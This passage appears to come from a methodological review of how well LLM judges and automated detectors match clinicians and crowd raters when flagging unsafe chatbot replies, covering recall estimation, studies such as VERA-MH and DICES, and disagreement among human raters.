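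This uncertainty also affects the paper's conclusion about its training method. By the judge's labels, the method reduced the average rate of harmful replies from 23.5% to 9.9%. The paper argues that the judge's misses make this improvement look smaller than it is, which would be true if recall were the same for both models. If instead 13% of the replies the judge passed were unsafe for both models, the true rates would be about 33% and 22%, an improvement of about 12 points instead of 14. Labelling another hundred or so passed replies from the better model would show which assumption is more accurate.

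When misses are rarer, a sample of 100 passed replies is far too small to estimate recall. At a prevalence of 2%, the running detector passes 93,500 of 100,000 replies, and only 400 of those are inappropriate. A sample of 100 passed replies would contain no misses 65% of the time, making recall appear to be 100%. Yet finding no misses in 100 replies is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3% among passed replies, which would put recall as low as 36%. Even if the developer knew the detector's precision exactly, they would have to label about 9,200 passed replies to estimate recall within five percentage points.

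The developer can get a more precise estimate by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose a second detector, or a lower threshold on the same one, flags 3,000 of the 93,500 passed replies as suspicious, and these contain 300 of the 400 misses. People label 300 of the suspicious replies and 1,000 of the rest. The weighted estimate of the number of misses then has a margin of error of about 210, compared with about 330 if the same 1,300 labels were spread at random. The 1,000 labels from the rest are still needed, because without them the estimate would leave out every inappropriate reply that neither search flags.

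## How closely automated ratings match clinicians

Missing an inappropriate reply is especially harmful when the user is suicidal, psychotic or recovering from surgery. Clinicians are best qualified to judge replies to these users, and in 2026 several teams compared LLM judges with them. Some LLM judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a judge good enough to use, because agreement varies with the question asked and most of the studies provide little information about missed dangerous replies.

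### Suicide risk

VERA-MH is an automated safety test from Spring Health, a mental-health company. A language model plays a user at some level of suicide risk, a chatbot replies, and an LLM judge rates the conversation. Bentley, Belli and colleagues simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 to check the judge (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026). Six clinicians, three per conversation, rated whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of AI. On each of these five dimensions, they could rate the chatbot's behaviour as the best available, as flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone, or as having "high potential for harm". They could also mark a dimension as irrelevant to the conversation.

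The clinicians agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. Alpha between GPT-4o, acting as the judge, and the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81, and the four judges tested ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. A majority rating is easier to match than one person's, so 0.81 doesn't show that the judge was better than a clinician. Bentley and colleagues also counted GPT-4o as one more rater on the panel, which is a fairer comparison. Alpha was then 0.76, which suggests that the judge agreed with the clinicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on the design of the test, concludes from the same study that the judge's output can generally be trusted in this setting.

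The errors on harmful behaviour are less reassuring. The majority of clinicians chose "high potential for harm" for 106 of the 450 ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 82 of these (77%) and GPT-5.2 identified 90 (85%), with the other two judges in between. Sonnet had the highest alpha of the four judges, so a developer who chose by alpha would have picked the judge that missed the most harmful behaviour in this sample, though the difference of eight ratings between Sonnet and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

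The overall recall also combines different kinds of failure. Clinicians and GPT-4o gave the most severe rating about equally often for not asking about risk (54% and 50% of ratings) and for not guiding the user to human help (50% and 56%). Clinicians gave it more often than GPT-4o for not respecting the limits of AI (14% and 3%), which includes diagnosing the user and describing suicide methods. Only ten of the clinicians' 1,350 ratings were severe because the chatbot had shared information about suicide methods. The recall figures therefore mostly reflect omissions, such as failing to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts.

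### A judge that agrees with doctors more than they agree with each other

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called SIM-VAIL. A language model plays a user with a vulnerability, such as psychosis or insecure attachment, and tries to draw out unsafe replies over several turns. An LLM judge scores each reply from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful). Twenty-seven doctors recruited online gave 488 ratings to 375 exchanges. The correlation between the judge and an individual doctor was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors.

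A judge can exceed the doctors' own agreement without being a better rater than a doctor with unlimited time. Each doctor's score combines an opinion that doctors share with some personal variation. If the personal part is independent from one doctor to the next, a judge that tracked the shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation with one doctor of

√0.41 = 0.64

The judge reached 0.49, and dividing that by 0.64 gives about 0.77, an estimate of its correlation with the average opinion of a very large group of doctors. That is a fairly strong relationship, but the judge could still make errors that the doctors would agree were errors. It was easy to exceed 0.41 because the doctors agreed so little with each other.

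Weilnhammer and colleagues chose exchanges in roughly equal numbers from all ten levels of the judge's score, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a sample with mostly similar scores. Before calculating the correlation, they also subtracted each doctor's average score, so differences in overall strictness did not count as disagreement. Seventeen of the 27 doctors gave no specialty, and the other ten included six family doctors but no psychiatrist. In a separate check, Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist who had helped write the simulated users' profiles, rated 270 whole conversations. Agreement with the judge, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.73.

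Neither check shows how many harmful replies the judge missed, because the researchers did not set a score above which the doctors' ratings counted as "harmful".

### Questions from real patients

The best evidence from real users comes from the Mayo Clinic assistant that answers questions about surgery. Collaco and colleagues compared their automated judge with physicians on 1,285 replies to 112 patients. Both sorted the replies into four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly. They chose the same category for 93.1% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.852.

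The judge caught 90% of the 357 incorrect replies in the sample, a recall estimate with a 95% interval from 87% to 93%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because many replies went to the same patients. The "incorrect" category included incomplete answers and cases where the assistant had no relevant guidance, so not all of these replies were dangerous. The researchers do not report recall separately for replies that could have injured someone.

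The researchers examined the judge's 50 false flags. Half were replies that the judge rated as incomplete or not specific enough, and another ten gave generic or overcautious advice to seek emergency care. In these cases, the judge was mostly stricter than the physicians. The researchers did not review the 35 missed replies in the same way, although those matter more for safety. The assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may get the same medical facts wrong.

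Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, studied ten chatbots that use German clinical guidelines to answer rheumatology patients' questions. An LLM judge rated all 6,291 replies, and two rheumatologists each rated a random sample of 100. The researchers used AC2, a version of Gwet's AC1 for ordered ratings, to measure agreement. For safety, the judge's AC2 was 0.91 with one rheumatologist and 0.96 with the other. For adherence to the guideline, which only one rheumatologist rated, it was 0.38.

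The high safety figures are weak evidence that the judge can recognise an unsafe reply, because nearly all the replies were safe. The judge gave 95.3% of all replies the top safety rating. If a rheumatologist gave 95 of 100 replies the top rating, a program that gave all 100 the top rating would have an AC2 of at least 0.95.

The judge flagged 11 of the 6,291 replies as potentially unsafe. Both rheumatologists agreed with the judge about only one of them, which stated that patients could take cortisone by injection under the skin during a flare. Nobody knows how many unsafe replies the judge missed. Even if a random sample of 100 contained no unsafe replies, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, or roughly 190 replies in the full collection. Wilhelmi and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a test on a sample enriched with unsafe replies. They also used the rheumatologists' ratings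 of the 100 replies both to refine the judge's instructions and to measure its agreement, so agreement may be lower on new replies. Collaco and colleagues avoided this problem by refining their judge on separate practice questions.

### Agreement depends on the question

In the rheumatology study, the judge and the physicians disagreed most about matters other than safety. The judge gave only 21.9% of all replies the top rating for readiness to show to patients, while the two rheumatologists gave it to 93% and 86% of their sample. The rheumatologists agreed closely with each other on this rating, so the gap isn't simply due to the lack of a clear answer. The judge also agreed little with the two physicians on how difficult the patient's question was, with AC2 values of only 0.15 and 0.19.

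Reese and colleagues, in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, found a similar range for replies to users who show signs of psychosis. They adapted published case descriptions into 16 messages from users with delusions or hallucinations, and collected replies from four chatbots. With psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions to ask about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated the user's delusion. Two people with guidance from clinicians but no clinical training answered the questions for every reply and settled disagreements by discussion. The study therefore compares LLM judges with laypeople applying clinicians' rules.

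The two human raters had a kappa of 0.80 before they discussed their ratings. Measured against the labels they then agreed on, kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three judges did no better than Gemini alone, with a kappa of 0.74. On individual questions, a single judge's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Gemini had a kappa of 1.00 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. The majority vote had a kappa of 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or built on the delusion.

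That second question matters for safety. One user claimed to have special powers and believed that hostile forces wanted to steal them. Llama 3.1 suggested that the user create a protective barrier, either physical or metaphysical. A judge that is excellent at checking for a referral could still miss replies like this, and an overall kappa would partly hide the problem. The figures for single questions are uncertain because each is based on 64 replies to only 16 messages. The paper also doesn't report how many inappropriate replies each judge missed.

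Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested more criteria on a larger sample. Six Rwandan clinicians rated replies to 524 questions from community health workers, from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria. Two clinicians rated each reply and discussed any scores more than one point apart. The best of five LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent to the clinicians on four criteria, meaning that its expected score was convincingly within 0.2 points of theirs. This tests average leniency, so a judge could pass and still disagree with the clinicians about many individual replies.

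None of the five judges found any demographic bias in about 3,000 replies, although the clinicians sometimes did. Percentage agreement can hide this kind of failure. *Artificial Authority* describes an experiment by Diekmann and colleagues in which five judges rated 1,080 answers to medical questions. Their average agreement with experts was 96.6% on bias, but a judge that never flags bias can score that well if bias is rare. Agreement was 97.6% on whether an answer matched the scientific consensus, 70% on how much harm it could do, 68% on missing content and 49% on empathy.

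In these studies, automated judges tend to do best on questions that are easy to check in the text, such as whether a reply mentions professional help. They do worse when they have to decide what is missing, how much harm could follow or how a patient would receive the reply. Developers should therefore validate a judge on each criterion separately.

### Missed problems when information is incomplete

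In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed the second half of the user's last message from medical conversations and checked whether chatbots noticed the missing information or answered confidently anyway. Two independent clinicians rated 50 replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They agreed on 74%, with a kappa of 0.47.

The stricter clinician considered 24 of the 50 replies inappropriate. The next table uses that clinician's ratings as the reference labels. The second clinician's figures can be calculated from the two clinicians' totals and their rate of agreement.

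| Rater | Caught, out of 24 inappropriate | Wrongly flagged, out of 26 appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second clinician | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15 | 2 |

Measured against the stricter clinician, Grok and Gemini did about as well as the second clinician, while GPT-5.5 and Claude missed about two thirds of the inappropriate replies. Using the stricter clinician as the reference makes all the other raters look lenient, but GPT-5.5 and Claude also missed more than half of the 15 replies that the second clinician judged inappropriate. All four models passed 31 replies, and the stricter clinician rejected eight of those, so combining the models' ratings would still have missed them.

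The four judges had also written the replies, and GPT-5.5's ratings show the risk of letting a model judge itself. On the full set of 200 replies, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own as overconfident, while the other three judges together rated 30% of those same replies as overconfident. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 rated every chatbot leniently.

The sample is small, and some of the shortened messages were unnatural. Of the 33 different messages behind the 50 replies, 24 ended mid-word and 14 could still be answered. These flaws probably don't explain why the judges were more lenient than the clinicians, because the difference was larger than in the full sample on the 28 replies where Afrasyab considered the missing information clinically important.

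Automated judges are sometimes more lenient than clinicians and sometimes harsher. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o understated harm in 61 comparisons with individual clinicians and overstated it in 53. Williams and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than clinicians on eight of 11 criteria and GPT-5 was harsher on eight. Developers therefore can't apply the same correction for leniency to every judge.

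### Why the agreement figures cannot be ranked

The next table puts the studies side by side. "Problem replies" are those that allow an estimate of how many the judge missed.

| Study | Sample | Human raters | Agreement among people | Judge's agreement with people | Problem replies | Users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide risk (VERA-MH) | 90 conversations, 450 ratings | 6 clinicians | alpha 0.77 | alpha 0.77 to 0.82 with the majority | 106 ratings of high potential for harm | Simulated |
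| Psychosis | 64 replies, 7 questions each | 2 people without clinical training | kappa 0.80 | kappa 0.56 to 0.75 with agreed labels | Not reported | Adapted from case descriptions |
| Surgery | 1,285 replies | 3 physicians | Reported only in a supplement | 93.1%, kappa 0.852 with agreed labels | 357 incorrect replies | Real |
| Mental health (SIM-VAIL) | 375 exchanges, 488 ratings | 27 doctors | correlation 0.41 | correlation 0.49 with one doctor | No cut-off for harm | Simulated |
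| Rheumatology | 100 of 6,291 replies | 2 rheumatologists | AC2 0.60 to 0.97 on six criteria | AC2 0.91 and 0.96 on safety, 0.38 on guidelines | Too few to estimate | Real |
| Missing information | 50 replies | 2 independent clinicians | kappa 0.47 | kappa 0.26 to 0.55 with the stricter clinician | 24 inappropriate replies | Shortened test conversations |
| Rwandan health workers | Replies to 524 questions | 6 clinicians | average kappa 0.32 | average kappa 0.22 | Not reported | Questions written by health workers |

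The figures for the judges, such as 93.1% for the surgery judge and 0.49 for the SIM-VAIL judge, are not a sound basis for ranking them. The statistics measure different things, and how common bad replies are affects them differently. The next table applies the surgery judge's recall and specificity to its actual sample, where 27.8% of replies were incorrect, and to a hypothetical sample where only 2% were.

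| Measure | 27.8% incorrect | 2% incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage agreement | 93% | 95% |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Correlation | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The judge has the same error rates in both columns. At 2%, its correlation would be slightly lower than the SIM-VAIL judge's 0.49, but its percentage agreement would rise.

Correlation also ignores a constant difference in strictness. Suppose a clinician gives four replies harm scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and a judge gives them 1, 3, 5 and 7. The correlation is 1, even though the judge scores every reply two points lower. If a score of 7 or more triggers a warning, the judge misses one of the two replies that the clinician would flag. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (2025) therefore separately measures whether a judge ranks replies in the same order as people, whether its scores match theirs, and whether it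 is systematically more lenient.

*TherapyGym* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.56 between its automated judge and human raters of therapy chatbots, and cites for comparison a reliability of 0.59 from a 1986 study of the same rating scale. The closeness of these figures doesn't show that the judge is nearly as reliable as a person, because they are different statistics and come from different conversations.

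### Which uses the results support

No study in the comparison combines real users with a large number of replies that clinicians considered dangerous. The surgery study has real patients and plenty of incorrect replies, but it doesn't separate the harmful ones. VERA-MH has 106 ratings of serious potential harm, but its users are simulated, and clinicians rated the realism of their communication at an average of only 2.9 out of 5. The rheumatology study had too few unsafe replies to test the judge.

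All the teams also chose or wrote the instructions for the judges they tested. In the VERA-MH study, the clinicians worked for the company that built the test and trained together on its rating rules. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised agreement. The studies by Afrasyab and by Williams and colleagues compared general-purpose models rather than validating a judge of their own, and found weaker agreement. Their tasks were also less tightly defined, so the weaker agreement may not be due to their independence.

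The results support using a judge to help clinicians monitor a chatbot with a narrow scope and written guidance. At the Mayo Clinic, physicians who read only the flagged replies would have found 90% of the incorrect ones while reading 71% fewer replies. They would still need to sample the replies the judge passed, which include the 35 incorrect ones it missed. Collaco and colleagues recommend using a judge to assist physicians rather than replace them. They note that showing a judge is equivalent to physicians would require setting a margin in advance, as in the formal replacement tests.

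A judge like the one in VERA-MH can also help developers find common omissions, such as rarely asking about suicidal thoughts. Using it to compare chatbots is riskier. With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha with the clinicians' majority was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The intervals for these two figures don't overlap, although each figure is based on only 30 conversations.

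The evidence does not support relying on an automated judge alone to decide whether a reply to a vulnerable user is safe. Even the VERA-MH judge with the highest recall missed 16 of the 106 cases in which most clinicians saw a high potential for harm.

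## Whether human judgement supplies one correct label

When most clinicians on a panel see a high potential for harm in a reply, their judgement becomes the reference label, and the dissenting judgements are not counted. Recall, specificity and every corrected count are then calculated as if that label were true. Some researchers think this is a reasonable way to set a standard. Others argue that people hold different and equally defensible views about many replies, so "agreement with humans" could mean agreement with any of several views.

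### Scoring a detector on the whole vote

The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, a competition first held in October 2015, scored detectors on how well they predicted the split in raters' labels as well as the label most raters chose. *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*, by Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, describes the first round, in which six teams tried to detect chatbot turns that make a conversation hard to continue. In one example, a chatbot says it is nice to go shopping alone and, two turns later, that it is fun to go with somebody. Raters put themselves in the user's place and chose one of three labels: "not a breakdown" if the conversation was easy to continue, "possible breakdown" if it was difficult to continue smoothly, and "breakdown" if it was difficult to continue.

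Thirty online workers labelled each chatbot turn in the test set of 80 Japanese conversations. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. For each turn, a detector had to output a single label and predict how the votes would split. The organisers compared the single label with the most common vote if it had more than half the total. Otherwise they counted the turn as "not a breakdown".

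Suppose that, of the 30 raters of the shopping turn, 6 had chosen "not a breakdown", 12 "possible breakdown" and 12 "breakdown". No label would have more than half the votes, so the reference label would be "not a breakdown". The next table compares three detectors on this turn.

| Predicted split (none, possible, breakdown) | Single label | Correct? | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Mean squared error |
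| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | Not a breakdown | Yes | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 0, 0, 1 | Breakdown | No | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Possible breakdown | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two columns measure the distance between the predicted split and the actual one, so lower is better. If p is the raters' share for a label, q is the detector's share and m is the average of the two, then

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

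The sums run over the three labels, and a share of zero adds nothing. The result is 0 for identical splits and 1 for splits with no label in common. For the detector that is certain of a breakdown, the raters' shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the detector's are 0, 0 and 1, and the averages are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The two sums are 0.277 and 0.515, and half their total is 0.40. Mean squared error is simpler to calculate, and here it is (0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6²) / 3 = 0.19.

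Under the majority rule, only the detector that reports no problem gets credit, although 24 of the 30 raters saw a problem. The published scores suggest that such turns were common. Only 37% of the individual votes in the test set were "not a breakdown", but about 62% of the turns must have had that reference label, because an entry that flagged almost nothing (its recall on breakdowns was 1.5%) was 62.8% accurate. That entry had the fourth-highest accuracy of 16. The entry with the highest F1 for breakdowns and possible breakdowns together, 0.798, had the lowest accuracy, 44.2%.

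The detector that best predicted the three-way split, with a divergence of 0.105, caught only 8.6% of breakdowns with its single labels. Its predictions of the split can still be useful, because a developer could ignore the single label and flag every turn where the detector predicts that at least, say, a third of people will see a problem.

Higashinaka and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution measures are hard to interpret. Like accuracy, these measures can also mislead when inappropriate replies are rare. Suppose 80% of raters object to each of the same 2% of a chatbot's replies, and nobody objects to the rest. A program that always predicts no objections has a mean squared error of 0.02 × 0.8², or 0.013. A detector that predicts 80% for the bad replies and 15% for the others separates the two perfectly, but has a higher error of 0.98 × 0.15², or 0.022.

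### What merging the labels removes

The organisers also scored the detectors with "possible breakdown" and "breakdown" merged into one label. Merging the labels raised kappa among the raters from 0.20 to 0.27, so some of their disagreement was about how bad a turn was rather than whether anything was wrong with it.

Merging also changed which turns counted as inappropriate. The published recall figures are consistent only with 543 turns counting as breakdowns after the merger, compared with about 330 before it. More than 200 turns, roughly a quarter of the test set, went from acceptable to inappropriate without any rater changing a vote. The shopping turn in the example would be one of them, because its 24 votes for some kind of breakdown form a clear majority once merged.

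Later editions still asked for both a label and a distribution. The third, described on the *Dialogue Breakdown Detection* page of DSTC6, part of a series of dialogue competitions, typically used 30 raters per turn. Researchers who reused the data often simplified it. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein, 2019) treated breakdown labels as a sign of the user's dissatisfaction, although the raters had not judged satisfaction.

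In *ChatChecker*, Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) merged the two breakdown labels because they found the distinction blurry. They also dropped the distribution measures because their detector doesn't predict how raters will divide between the labels. On English conversations from the fifth challenge, the detector, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 0.716, a recall of 0.818, an F1 of 0.764 and an accuracy of 66.9%. Together, these figures imply that about 65% of the turns counted as breakdowns. Flagging every turn would have given an F1 of 0.79, higher than the detector's. On the Japanese conversations, where about 47% of turns counted as breakdowns, the detector's F1 was 0.832, far above the 0.64 for flagging every turn.

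The merged label is the same for a turn that 16 of 30 raters found slightly awkward and one that all 30 found impossible to answer. A developer who wants to fix the worst turns first can't identify them from the merged data.

### The question put to raters

Raters can agree perfectly and still supply the wrong label for a developer's purpose, because the label depends on the question they were asked. Babakov and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Inappropriate Messages on Sensitive Topics that Could Harm a Company's Reputation*, asked whether a reply could harm the reputation of the company behind the chatbot. By that standard, answering "I think so" to a racist claim is a serious failure. The same reply may be fine under the breakdown question, because the user can easily carry on. The interview chatbot's remark about having no feet, by contrast, derails the conversation without embarrassing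 anyone much. A detector validated on one of these questions may therefore fail on the other, even if its human labels were all correct.

The form of the question also matters. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots refuse requests about subjects such as suicide, drugs and weapons. Two students, one a doctoral student in psychology, independently rated 50 replies on four criteria. An LLM judge, Qwen 3.5 397B, rated the same replies.

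| Criterion | Scale | Kappa between the two people | Judge's kappa with each person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses the request | Yes or no | 0.85 | 0.79 and 0.65 |
| Points to outside help | Yes or no | 0.89 | 1.00 and 0.89 |
| Uses a psychological strategy | 1 to 5 | 0.20 | 0.26 and 0.18 |
| Fits the user's situation | 1 to 5 | 0.29 | 0.19 and 0.26 |

On the two graded criteria, the judge agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, which looks respectable by the human-level standard that the Alternative Annotator Test formalises. But the judge gave higher scores than both people, by an average of 0.56 and 0.94 points on psychological strategy and 0.18 and 0.28 on fit. If a developer treated a score below 3 as inappropriate, a judge this lenient would pass some replies that both people rejected.

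Agreement is low partly because this version of kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a full disagreement. The judge was within one point of each person on 70% to 90% of the graded ratings. The study also can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the graded scale and how much from the qualities being rated. Raters can see in the text whether a reply mentions a helpline, but judging whether it fits the user's situation takes interpretation, even on a yes-or-no scale.

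Barmina and colleagues suspect that the human raters compared the replies with psychological theory in general, while the judge accounted for how little a one-line request reveals about the user. They did not test this, but if they are right, the judge and the raters applied different criteria, and treating their disagreement as the judge's error assumes that the raters' criteria were the intended ones. The researchers use the judge only to compare versions of a chatbot and advise caution about its absolute scores on psychological strategy.

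### Experts against a diverse crowd

Yes-or-no questions about safety can divide people just as much. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected unusually many opinions on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Omar and colleagues found an alpha of only 0.20 on one part of the dataset, DICES-350, whose 123 raters all lived in the United States. The researchers who built the dataset aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, defined by three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

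The researchers removed 19 raters who seemed careless, for example by working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Safety experts who write rating guidelines also labelled each conversation. One expert gave a label and a pool of five verified it. The expert label and the crowd's majority label differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of the conversations, only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4%, only the crowd's label was.

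How bad this looks for a detector depends on which labels it has to match. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts called exactly half of them unsafe, the figures per 100 conversations would be:

| | Crowd: unsafe | Crowd: safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts: unsafe | 20 | 30 |
| Experts: safe | 4 | 46 |

A detector that matched the crowd's majority label on every reply would have a recall of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.92 against the expert labels, so it would seem to miss most unsafe replies. If it matched the experts instead, it would have a recall of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.61 against the crowd's labels, and would seem to flag far too many safe replies. Its accuracy would be 66% in both cases. A developer trying to improve the detector would need to know which group was right, and the agreement figures don't show that.

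Latine raters also agreed with each other significantly more than raters in other groups did on one measure, and white raters did so on two others. The groups had only 13 to 25 members, so this is weak evidence about those populations, but it does suggest that a label can depend on who happens to be on the panel.

Most projects use three to five raters, so the majority label also depends partly on who happens to be chosen. Suppose 40% of a population would call a reply unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen raters would call it unsafe 35% of the time, a majority of five 32% of the time, and a majority of 104 between 1% and 2% of the time. A detector tested against three raters would therefore be marked right or wrong on such a reply partly by chance.

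The second part of the dataset, DICES-990, has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India. In one conversation, the chatbot says "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though", which some people may find considerate and others manipulative. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reuses these conversations with an average of 72 answers per question. A model has to predict the spread of answers, so one that always gave the majority's answer would do badly on a divided question.

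### When a single rater finds both answers reasonable

A single rater may also find both "appropriate" and "inappropriate" defensible, but has to pick one if the form allows only one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this a forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater ticks every answer that seems reasonable.

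Forcing raters to choose one label can make a better judge look worse. Suppose 100 replies include 10 that are clearly inappropriate, 70 that are clearly acceptable and 20 on which either answer is defensible. The raters, forced to choose, label all 20 acceptable. Judge A labels every clear case correctly but calls the 20 borderline replies inappropriate. Judge B agrees with the raters on the borderline replies but misses half of the clearly inappropriate ones.

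| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy against forced choices | 80% | 95% |
| Kappa against forced choices | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Errors if either answer is accepted on borderline replies | 0 | 5 |

By accuracy and kappa, a developer would choose Judge B, which lets through five replies that nobody would defend.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked commercial language models for both forced choices and response sets, and found that the models handled borderline cases very differently. When judging whether a summary was fluent, the probability that a model that chose "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Judges chosen using the usual agreement measures were sometimes up to 31% worse at the final task than those chosen using the researchers' own method. In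 one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a measure based on forced choices, but choosing it added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

The study's weak point is its human data, which contained only forced choices. The researchers therefore had to assume how often people would have accepted the other answer, and they tried a range of values taken from the models. The study did not measure how often real raters of chatbot replies find both answers reasonable. It shows that reversals can happen within that range of values, but not how common they are.

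This problem also affects corrected counts. Prediction-powered inference, for example, treats each human label in the calibration sample as correct. If raters tend to choose "acceptable" whenever they are torn, the corrected prevalence will estimate the share of replies they call inappropriate when forced to choose. That may be well below the share they would be willing to call inappropriate.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters how to resolve borderline cases or giving them a clearly defined "maybe" option. Where that is impossible, they suggest collecting response sets from both the judge and people and comparing them. For projects that already have forced-choice ratings, they found in their experiments that collecting both forced choices and response sets on about 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

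### A written policy or a spread of opinion

The first of these recommendations is also the main argument for a single label. An operator has to show a reply or block it, so someone must decide what happens to borderline replies. Writing that decision down and training raters to apply it gives a detector a definite target. The VERA-MH clinicians, who trained together, agreed fairly well on a difficult subject. In the breakdown challenge, researchers who labelled 100 earlier conversations had a kappa of 0.28, compared with 0.20 for the online workers, but the researchers' agreement was still poor and the two groups rated different conversations.

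A single label has another advantage when a reply contains a factual mistake. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs and only four of ten raters notice, the reply is still inappropriate and the other six raters are wrong. A detector trained to predict the 40/60 split would learn to reproduce their error.

The opposing argument is that a policy doesn't settle the disagreement but moves it to whether the rules are acceptable. Trained raters agree because they have learned the same rules, so their agreement is little evidence that users would accept those rules. On 30% of conversations, the experts in DICES, who help write such guidelines, saw a problem that most of a diverse crowd did not. A majority vote can also override a minority with good reason to object. If a remark insults a group that makes up a tenth of the panel, every member may recognise the insult and still be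 outvoted.

Both arguments are right about some replies. The main question is how much of the disagreement is error, which few studies can determine. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from noise. Even their removal of careless raters involved a guess, because a person who sincerely found every conversation safe would also have given the same label throughout. A developer could learn more by asking raters to review the disputed replies. If raters change their minds after seeing the policy or a fact they missed, the first label was probably a mistake. If they understand the policy and still object, training them again would only hide the objection.

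Even when a project keeps every rater's vote, someone still has to choose what share of raters must object for a reply to count as inappropriate. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy decision. If 30% of raters object to a reply and a detector flags it, the flag is correct under a 20% cutoff but a false positive under a 50% cutoff. A developer of a chatbot for teenagers might reasonably choose the lower cutoff, and can do so later without collecting new labels if the project kept the individual votes.

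### Where the disagreement falls

When inappropriate replies are rare, disagreement between raters usually makes recall much less certain than specificity. The effect on the two would be similar if raters disagreed equally often about good and bad replies. Mishra and colleagues' two annotators may have agreed on up to 94.5% of replies overall, but they could have agreed on at most 64% of the replies that either of them marked as harmful.

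DICES shows the same concentration of disagreement when conversations are sorted by the expert labels. Assuming the experts called half the conversations unsafe, the crowd's majority disagreed with them on 60% of those and on 8% of the ones they called safe. Sorting by the crowd's majority label reverses the pattern. Under the same assumption, the experts disagreed with the crowd on 39% of the conversations it called safe and 17% of those it called unsafe. Which class has more disagreement therefore depends partly on whose labels define the classes.

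In the PsychoSafe ratings, disagreement was often in the middle of the scale. When the first rater gave a reply 1 or 5 for psychological strategy, the judge's score differed by 0.26 points on average, compared with 1.26 points when that rater gave 2, 3 or 4. Part of that gap comes from the scale itself, since the judge's score can differ from a 1 or a 5 in only one direction. There was also some disagreement at the extremes, as the second rater gave very low scores to some short refusals that the judge rated highly.

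A developer can reduce this problem by reporting recall separately for unanimous and split votes. Suppose three raters label 1,000 replies, and a majority calls 20 of them inappropriate, 10 unanimously and 10 by two votes to one. A detector that catches all 10 unanimous cases and five of the split ones has a recall of 0.75, and one of the three raters also passed each reply it missed. A detector that catches all the split cases but misses five unanimous ones has the same recall, but its misses are much harder to excuse because all three raters called those replies inappropriate.
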